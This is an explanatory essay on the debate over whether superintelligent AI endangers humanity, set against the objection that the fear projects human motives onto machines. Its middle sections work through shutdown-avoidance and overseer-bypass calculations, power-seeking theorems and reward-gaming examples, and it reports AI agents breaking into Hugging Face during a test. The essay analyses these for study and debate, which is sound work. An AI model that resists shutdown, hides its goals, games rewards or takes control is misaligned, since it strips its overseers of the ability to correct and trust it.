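# Whether superintelligent AI threatens human survival, and the objection that the fear treats machines as if they were human

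## The question and the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a system could escape human control and end human civilisation. Others think the argument is mistaken. Some doubt that engineers can build superintelligence, at least with current methods. Some think very capable AI would be dangerous only in the way that other powerful products are. And some suspect that the whole fear comes from picturing the machine as a person, with a person's ambition and dislike of dying. By the end of 2026 the dispute had reached the United States Congress, and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems were taking part.

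### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions. The first is whether anyone can build a superintelligence, and whether current methods are enough. Current methods are large language models and related neural networks, which engineers improve with more data, more computation and more training by trial and reward, without a new kind of design. The second question is whether a superintelligence, if built, would threaten humanity. The third is how to describe AI systems. People who fear AI often say that a system might want things, resist shutdown or deceive its makers. Critics reply that these words imply a psychology that only evolved animals have. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander have debated this objection in letters.

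An answer to one of these does not fix the answers to the others. Take Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford University. In conversation with the podcast host Yascha Mounk, he put extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". He would not rule it out, but he thought biological warfare and nuclear war far more real. Yet Kaplan does not belittle what AI can do. Mounk introduced him as someone who has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. (That is Mounk's summary of Kaplan's view, not Kaplan's own wording.)

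A researcher can also consistently regard language models as a dead end and fear whatever design replaces them. Warnings about superintelligence are decades older than language models, so the early warnings cannot have depended on those models. Other people reject the premise that superintelligence is coming. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein did so in remarks that Common Dreams quoted in November 2026, and said the danger comes from the people who control the software.

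The question of description is the easiest to overlook, and an event in July 2026 shows why it needs separate treatment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal) when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and had sacrificed themselves for the group. Kaplan called the same event "a total failure of the test environment", blamed the people who had designed the test, and promised to interrupt Mounk whenever he used anthropomorphic language.

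The two men disagree about both what happened and which words describe it. Kaplan objects to the vocabulary, but he also said that these systems can do a lot of damage.

| Whose position | Can superintelligence be built, and by current methods? | Would it endanger humanity? | Do human terms fit AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, in conversation with Mounk | Something like general intelligence may already exist (Mounk's summary) | Very unlikely | No, they mislead |
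| Amodei | Progress is speeding up because AI now helps to build AI | Yes, if capabilities outrun safety work | He uses them freely |
| Prescod-Weinstein, in Common Dreams | It is not coming | The danger is the people in control | Not stated |
| Researchers who expect a new design to be necessary, and fear it | Yes, but not by current methods | Yes | Either answer is open to them |

### What the words mean

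Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but some definitions require more than others. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets a demanding standard, defining AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* requires only that a system match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. A claim that AGI has arrived, or that it is decades away, therefore means little unless we know which definition the speaker is using.

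Superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold either. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made the word familiar, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, speaks of AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which requires it to be better at everything but not necessarily by a large margin. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", while Elon Musk, reacting to the same piece of mathematics, wrote that it "has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*.

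An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of the definition includes futures where people survive but have lost all say over what happens to them, and it covers slow decline as well as sudden catastrophe. Kaplan uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean human extinction. Two people may therefore disagree about the size of the risk only because one counts futures that the other leaves out.

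Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. It differs from capability, which is how much a system can do, and a system can become more capable without becoming better aligned. Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as the Hugging Face agents could have caused catastrophic damage. Alignment also differs from control. OpenAI's leaders argued in November 2026 that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if its intelligence went too far beyond their understanding, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

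Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as motives, feelings or understanding, to something that is not human. The word usually implies a mistake, but not everyone who works with AI agents treats it as one. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) endorsed the advice that users should anthropomorphise agents more, because it helps to ask what one would need in the agent's place, waking with no memory and a task to finish. This is a claim about what helps people make useful predictions, and one can accept it without deciding whether the agent has motives. Not everyone who warns about superintelligent AI pictures a machine that resembles humans, either. Wang, in the post that Mint reported, used the phrase "alien mind".

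### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model (LLM) starts out as a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that came next, and shifts each number slightly in whatever direction would have improved the forecast. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. If the network ends up handling grammar or the capitals of Europe well, that is because doing so reduced its error, not because anyone typed in the rules or the names.

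The standard score for this stage is perplexity. Suppose the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually occurred in some test passage. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were choosing at random among twenty tokens. A perfect forecaster would score 1. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI describes the measure as its "closest approximation of model IQ". But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI.

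After this stage, a network is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so the developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. People or other models also compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass a test, and training strengthens the rewarded patterns of output.

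A developer makes an agent by running a trained model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a text that contains a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to write its next command. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the program stops it. Many such loops can run at the same time. Kaplan told Mounk that in the Hugging Face case, one program started about a thousand agents and gave each of them a problem from a test suite, or a variation on one. Kaplan sees this as one program doing many things at once, and thinks it is wrong to describe the agents as recruits or hordes.

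In this debate, "goal" can mean either the instruction someone types or the outcome that training has directed the model's behaviour towards. The outcome may not match the instruction, and much of the work on alignment concerns this gap.

### The public debate from 1965 to 2026

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 another British mathematician, I. J. Good, made the argument that later writers built on. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found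 it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point.

For decades little came of this. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was the first widely read, full-length argument for the danger. Within a year, and still before modern language models existed, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Bill Gates and Elon Musk had publicly voiced similar concern.

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a halt to the training of more advanced systems. The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May. Its single sentence called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua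 Bengio, as did Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The statement was deliberately kept short because a single sentence could attract more signatures than a long letter. It also committed the signatories to very little. It does not mention superintelligence or describe how extinction would happen, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about current methods or about whether machines have motives. Critics soon pointed out that some signatories were still building the technology.

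Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were less guarded in titling their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the title leaves open whether superintelligence can be built. That October, another Future of Life Institute letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching the initial training of models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and said that the company was "trying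 its best".

Amodei's essay, published days later, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that none of this meant halting the training of models.

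The newsletter author Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, and that President Trump refused. Alberto found readers divided between those who saw a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing and those who thought the plan far too weak. Dave Karpf (2026) replied more pointedly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

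In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in *Time* on 3 October, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gave even odds that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, Common Dreams reported. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

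Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The certification does not establish how much of the reasoning was Claude's.

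Wang's post of 22 November started from the proof. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports his argument that AI research demands less intellect than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI should soon be able to automate the research that improves it. He thought models were still held back by practical matters, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* lists as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. He also attacked the idea, common in his own industry, that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task left is to make it safe, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop.

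On 30 November both leading companies published proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would raise the limits as safety methods improved, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin observed that the statement did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation, including outside audits and speed limits on AI that builds AI. He still thought a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The main difference, as Diario TI pointed out, was that laboratories would decide by agreement under OpenAI's plan, whereas Amodei wanted the decisions made by law.

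Neither satisfied the people who were most worried. On 2 December, thezvi granted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he judged the standards to which Anthropic hopes to pull its rivals "woefully inadequate". In his weekly survey of the field that month, he wrote that plenty of people now said they opposed a "handover", Wang's word, but he thought hardly anyone had explained how to avoid one once a superintelligence existed, even an aligned one. Without such a plan, he considered it close to insane to keep trying to build a superintelligence.

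## The case that superintelligence threatens human survival

The main argument for the danger has four premises. Its defenders seldom write them out in a row, but they come to this:

1. Engineers will build AI systems that pursue goals in the world, and some of these systems will be far better at it than people are.
2. The goals of such systems will not reliably be the goals that their makers intended.
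3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the systems will tend to seek both, even at people's expense.
4. A sufficiently capable system that came into conflict with people could prevail.

If all four premises are true, building a superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If the other three were true but people could always defeat such a system, it would still be dangerous but would be unlikely to end civilisation.

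The claim that AI systems would seek resources and continued operation comes mainly from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain tendencies, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources, unless engineers explicitly counteracted them. Nick Bostrom combined this with a claim about how freely goals can vary. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* about goals that people specify badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude with the least hesitation that superintelligence threatens human survival. Bostrom is more careful. As the philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom flags most of his claims as speculative and never formulates the full argument, which is one reason critics have had to reconstruct it before attacking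 it.

Gallow also asks why an intelligent machine needs to want anything. A program could play chess or direct air traffic without desires, as most technology does. The question is fair for a language model that only continues text, but it has less force for agents, which companies deliberately run in a loop towards a goal that someone has typed in. Proponents of the argument mostly assume that an agent's behaviour over months would add up to the steady pursuit of one goal, but that is a separate question.

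### Orthogonality and the paperclip example

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will be just as good at finding ways to lose.

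Unlike the chess program, a language model has no separate scoring rule. Its abilities and tendencies come from the same training, so the chess example does not settle how freely the two can vary independently in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals can exist, both in theory and as physical systems.

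In the paperclip example, a superintelligent system has one final goal, to make paperclips. It can make more paperclips if it has more metal. People own most of the metal, they might switch the system off, and their bodies contain usable matter. The system therefore has a reason to remove them even if it does not dislike them. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

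The paperclip story is meant to separate skill at reaching goals from the tendency to tire of them or question them, not to forecast what will happen. We expect to find the two together in people. If a brilliant person cared only about paperclips, we would think he was ill, and we would expect him to get bored or wonder whether the project was worthwhile. But skill at reaching goals does not by itself produce boredom or doubt.

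Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described an older version of the paperclip story in which an agent turns the planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Proving a theorem is a respectable goal, so the danger in these stories does not depend on the goal being silly.

Even if orthogonality is true, it shows only that a superintelligence could have dangerous goals, and the risk argument needs the claim that such goals are likely. Yudkowsky pictures a vast map of possible minds on which all of humanity occupies a tiny circle. But engineers do not pick minds from this map at random. Gallow suggests that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to end up with a desire to perform that task than with any other particular desire. So defenders of the argument have to explain why training would fail to produce the desire it was meant to produce.

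### Why training by reward can miss the intended goal

Training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The score doesn't directly measure what the engineer intended or what inside the network produced the behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the conclusion of the risk argument but usefully describes how this kind of training can go wrong.

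One problem is that the score used to train an AI can measure the wrong thing, which researchers call reward mis-specification. In one experiment, an agent had to water tomatoes, and its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Russell imagines the same failure in a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. It induces tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

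The other failure, goal misgeneralisation, can happen even when the score is right. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. While keys are scarce, an agent that values keys only for opening chests behaves almost exactly like one that also values keys for their own sake. Both earn about the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. When the researchers' agent was moved to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to chop as fast as possible and stripped new environments bare.

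Current networks are hard to interpret, so engineers may not be able to look inside one, identify its goal and catch such mistakes before release. A system with a bad goal might also have a reason to conceal it.

Thorstad accepts all this but thinks it falls far short of what the argument requires. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is technically misaligned, but that is no cause for worry. A system that would disempower humanity must either give human disempowerment far too little weight or value something else so highly that it outweighs the disempowerment. He doubts that a system trained on the breadth of human writing would have such crude values. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone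 tumours. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This is decent evidence against one version of the danger, in which the machine takes every word literally, because language models are good at working out what people mean. But a model can describe the right action in conversation and still take a different one fifty steps into a task. Thorstad also says that a system with the goal of disempowering people would not announce it. Such a system would have given the same reassuring answer, so his question cannot distinguish a good goal from a well-hidden bad one. The chest-and-key failure can occur without any misunderstanding, because several goals fit the training record equally well and a system that understands the intended goal perfectly could still have acquired one of the others. Neither side can tell from small games how large the resulting error would be in a very capable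 system.

### Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Self-preservation is the simplest case.

An agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and 0 to leaving it unfinished. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will shut the agent down before it finishes. It can accept this chance, or prevent the shutdown and lose 0.01 in value.

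Accept: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

Prevent: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

An agent that picks the option with the higher expected value prevents the shutdown. The calculation has no term for a wish to survive or a fear of death, and an agent following the same rule would shut down if that helped to finish the task. This calculation is the standard answer to critics who say that the risk argument tacitly assumes human motives.

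The calculation does make other assumptions. It treats the goal as fixed, so the agent gives no weight to the possibility that people have a good reason for wanting to stop it. It also assumes that the agent will not drop the goal. Gallow offers some support for this, finding that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's present desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal has not been irrational, because it has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has.

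Whether the agent prevents its shutdown also depends on how much it values the future, because it loses 0.01 now for a benefit that arrives only when the task is done. Suppose that it discounts the future by 10 per cent at each step, and that the task finishes n steps from now. Preventing the shutdown adds 0.20 × 0.9ⁿ to the expected value, which exceeds 0.01 only if n is 28 or less. An agent that hardly discounts the future would prevent the shutdown even to protect a project lasting years.

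The calculation also includes no penalty for resisting, and a penalty of more than 0.19 would reverse the choice. If failed resistance always brings shutdown, the agent must succeed more than 81 per cent of the time for resisting to beat the 0.80 it gets by doing nothing. Good monitoring could keep a mediocre agent below that figure. The designers could also try to train the agent to dislike resisting, but they would then be relying on training by reward to instil the goal they intended.

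### How uncertainty about the goal changes the sum

Russell and his co-workers proposed making the agent uncertain about what it should achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot has a plan and can do one of three things: carry it out and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the off switch; switch itself off; or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

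Suppose that the robot gives its plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −2, and that the person knows which it is. If the robot waits, the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

Wait: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

Bypass: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−2) = 0.40

The chance of shutdown is still 20 per cent, and accepting it is still worth 0.80, but resisting has become the worse choice because shutdown now comes only when the plan would have done harm. A robot that disabled the switch would lose information it needs.

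*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot's incentive to wait in general form:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

U is the plan's value to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the expected value of acting at once or of the robot switching itself off, whichever is higher. The robot has reason to wait when Δ is at least zero. Here Δ is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

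The formula also shows how the arrangement can fail when the person makes the wrong decision some fraction of the time. The table uses the same numbers, with a penalty of 0.01 for resisting in every row.

| Agent and overseer | Accept possible shutdown | Prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal fixed, 20% chance of shutdown | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Unsure what is best, person never wrong | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Unsure, person wrong 10% of the time | 0.68 | 0.39 |
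| Unsure, person wrong 40% of the time | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Certain that the plan is good, person wrong 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A robot that is unsure of its plan does better to ignore its overseer once that person errs more than about a third of the time. A robot that is certain of its plan has a reason to bypass even a fairly reliable overseer. Both conditions become more worrying as capability grows, because a more capable system would have fewer doubts about its plans and people would be worse at judging them. The proposal also requires a robot whose final aim is the person's good, and engineers would still have to produce that aim by training. *The Off-Switch Game* does establish that goal-directed agents need not resist shutdown, so the premise about continued operation depends on how designers handle the goal.

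### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The shutdown calculation concerns a single goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines goals in general. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much reward at the next step counts relative to reward now. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes discounted reward.

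Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, whatever its reward function turns out to be:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can achieve starting from s, and E averages over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it starts in, and multiplying by the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states it can never leave has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

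The theorem describes what "most" reward functions favour, in a special sense of "most". Rearranging which state gets which reward turns one reward function into a family of them. Most reward functions favour an outcome if, in every such family, at least as many members favour it as oppose it. For example, a far-sighted agent might be able to end up permanently in shutdown or in either of two other states, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 assigned among the three. Of the six possible assignments, two give shutdown the highest reward, and in the other four the agent does better to stay running. With ninety-nine other final states, shutdown would be best in only one case out of a hundred.

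Turner and colleagues prove this in general for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then under most reward functions the optimal choice leads to the larger set. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, an agent facing a ghost can end the game at once or avoid the ghost and keep thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding the ghost tends to be optimal, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

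Their result covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to nearly optimal policies.) Optimal actions also don't always lead to more power. In one small environment they construct, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

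### The objections of Thorstad and Gallow

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that even with those caveats the theorem supports the fear much less than it seems to. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity is permanently disempowered. The argument for extinction depends on the third claim, which does not follow from the first two. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his projects, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

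His sharpest objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so the number of shuffled versions that would favor a different action is irrelevant to its choice. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most shuffles of the correct moral values, one of the last three would rank highest, but this gives us no reason to fear for the old lady. Turner and colleagues can reply that the shuffles represent our uncertainty about which reward function a designer will end up with. They concede that designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. That may well be true, but the theorem does not show how hard it is.

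Thorstad also asks us to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either engineers can neutralise dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep forever is much the same as being shut down. In the second case, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. A defender of the theorem could reply that nobody would buy an agent so easily distracted from its work. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the agent's goal is instead of counting possible goals.

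It seems, then, that we cannot estimate how likely a real system is to resist shutdown by counting shuffles. The objection does not affect the calculation with 0.80 and 0.99, which does not involve counting goals. That calculation applies to any agent that values an unfinished task and meets the other conditions. Whether real agents meet these conditions depends on their training.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar gap. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent strips resources from a region whenever it can gain more value by using them elsewhere. If the agent gives the region where humans live a low weight, things go badly for humans. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to his own willingness to grind coffee beans, which he cares little about. Designers would presumably give the human region a high weight, and the model contains no reason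 why they would fail. A defender has to find that reason elsewhere, presumably in the failures of training by reward.

Gallow works out what follows from the assumption of ignorance by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks which choices it would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one, so he has to compare probabilities instead of counting desires. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or resources. For example, stopping to gather resources would only delay an agent whose sole goal is to bring you a quart of milk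 as soon as possible.

The natural reply is that the milk example has a short deadline and that companies will not choose desires at random. They want agents that run projects for months, and gathering resources first often helps with a long, open-ended project. I. J. Good's self-improving machine would be pursuing such a project. But this reply is no longer an argument from ignorance, because it depends on what training selects for. If training can select for long projects, it might also select for leaving people in charge, so we have to look at how training turns out. Gallow reaches much the same view and asks for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

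In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing the agent's final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

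The shutdown sum suggests why the chance of success matters. An agent that would probably fail has a reason to leave people alone, whatever its goal. Gallow says that he would find a billion dollars useful but does not intend to pursue it, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. Those reasons would mostly disappear for a system that could take control quickly and almost certainly succeed, leaving only its other values, if any, to count against doing so. Gallow is right that a cost is something an agent does not want, so we cannot assume that every cost shrinks as intelligence grows. But greater capability would reduce the odds of failure for almost any goal, so whether a superintelligence could prevail also affects whether it would try.

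## The case that the fear projects human motives onto machines

Each agent in the calculations above starts with an aim, and the argument traces what that aim would lead it to do to people. Steven Pinker thinks the mistake comes earlier, when people who expect a superintelligence to turn on its makers attribute human motives to a machine that has no reason to have them. Other critics make the same objection to the vocabulary. They think that saying a program "wants" or "decides" something already assumes much of what the risk argument is meant to show.

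### Intelligence without ambition

In the 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," so the goal has to come from somewhere else.

Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive. Ancestors who beat rivals and gathered resources tended to leave more descendants, so human reasoning comes with a desire to do both. Pinker traces this desire to particular circuits in the primate brain. Computers have no such ancestry, and he denies that any law requires intelligent systems to become "ruthless megalomaniacs".

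He thinks the fear is persuasive largely because of an analogy. People are cleverer than other animals and have domesticated or exterminated many of them, and technologically advanced societies have done much the same to less advanced ones. By this analogy, a machine cleverer than people would do it to us. But the conquerors in all these cases were human, so the cases don't show whether the conquering came from intelligence or from the drives that evolved alongside it.

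Pinker accepts that machines can have purposes. He believes that thinking is a kind of information processing, which a brain or a computer can carry out, and he explains purpose as control: a system compares the present state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does in a very small way. But he denies that a machine with a purpose would also become ambitious without anyone intending it. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which he complained that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

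Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion from engineering, in a post that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun compared a robot that takes over the world to a car with a thousand-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn the engine off, and said that building one would take a whole series of stupid mistakes. A takeover would need a general AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", which implies that an AI would not want to rule unless someone designed it to. LeCun marked the post as not really serious. Muehlhauser assumed that this referred to the ending, where LeCun proposed building a specialised AI to destroy the malevolent one, and treated the rest as LeCun's actual opinion.

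### Why people see minds in machines

If the fear is a projection, psychology may help explain why so many intelligent people make it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. One explanation is that evolution could favour seeing agents where there are none, because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does an animal little harm, while failing to recognise a real predator may kill it.

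Chatbots produce fluent language, which until recently only people could do. Users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues call this response "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They think it may persist even in users who know they are talking to a computer.

These findings explain how people could come to fear a machine for no good reason. They do not show that this has happened, because suspected threats are sometimes real.

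Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, argues that describing AI in human terms does two kinds of harm. It exaggerates what AI systems can do, which Placani calls hype. It is also a fallacy that distorts moral judgements about a system's character and standing, who is responsible for what it does, and how far to trust it. Jerry Kaplan's complaint about the Hugging Face attack fits the second kind. If we say that the agents "decided" to break in, we are less likely to ask about the people who designed the test. Placani also thinks the problem is very hard to escape, because the name "artificial intelligence" already attributes a human characteristic to something that is not alive.

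Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* quotes that last remark and turns the charge against Nick Bostrom. It also revives the computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning about AI researchers who give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A programmer who does this assumes, without showing it, that the program understands something, and may fool himself before he fools anyone else. The essay concludes that people have to put goals into software, and that executable code contains nothing equivalent to desire or intent.

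The objection is more persuasive about programs that someone wrote line by line than about trained networks. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, though nobody had written an instruction to hoard keys. We still have to explain that behavior, even if we don't call it a desire.

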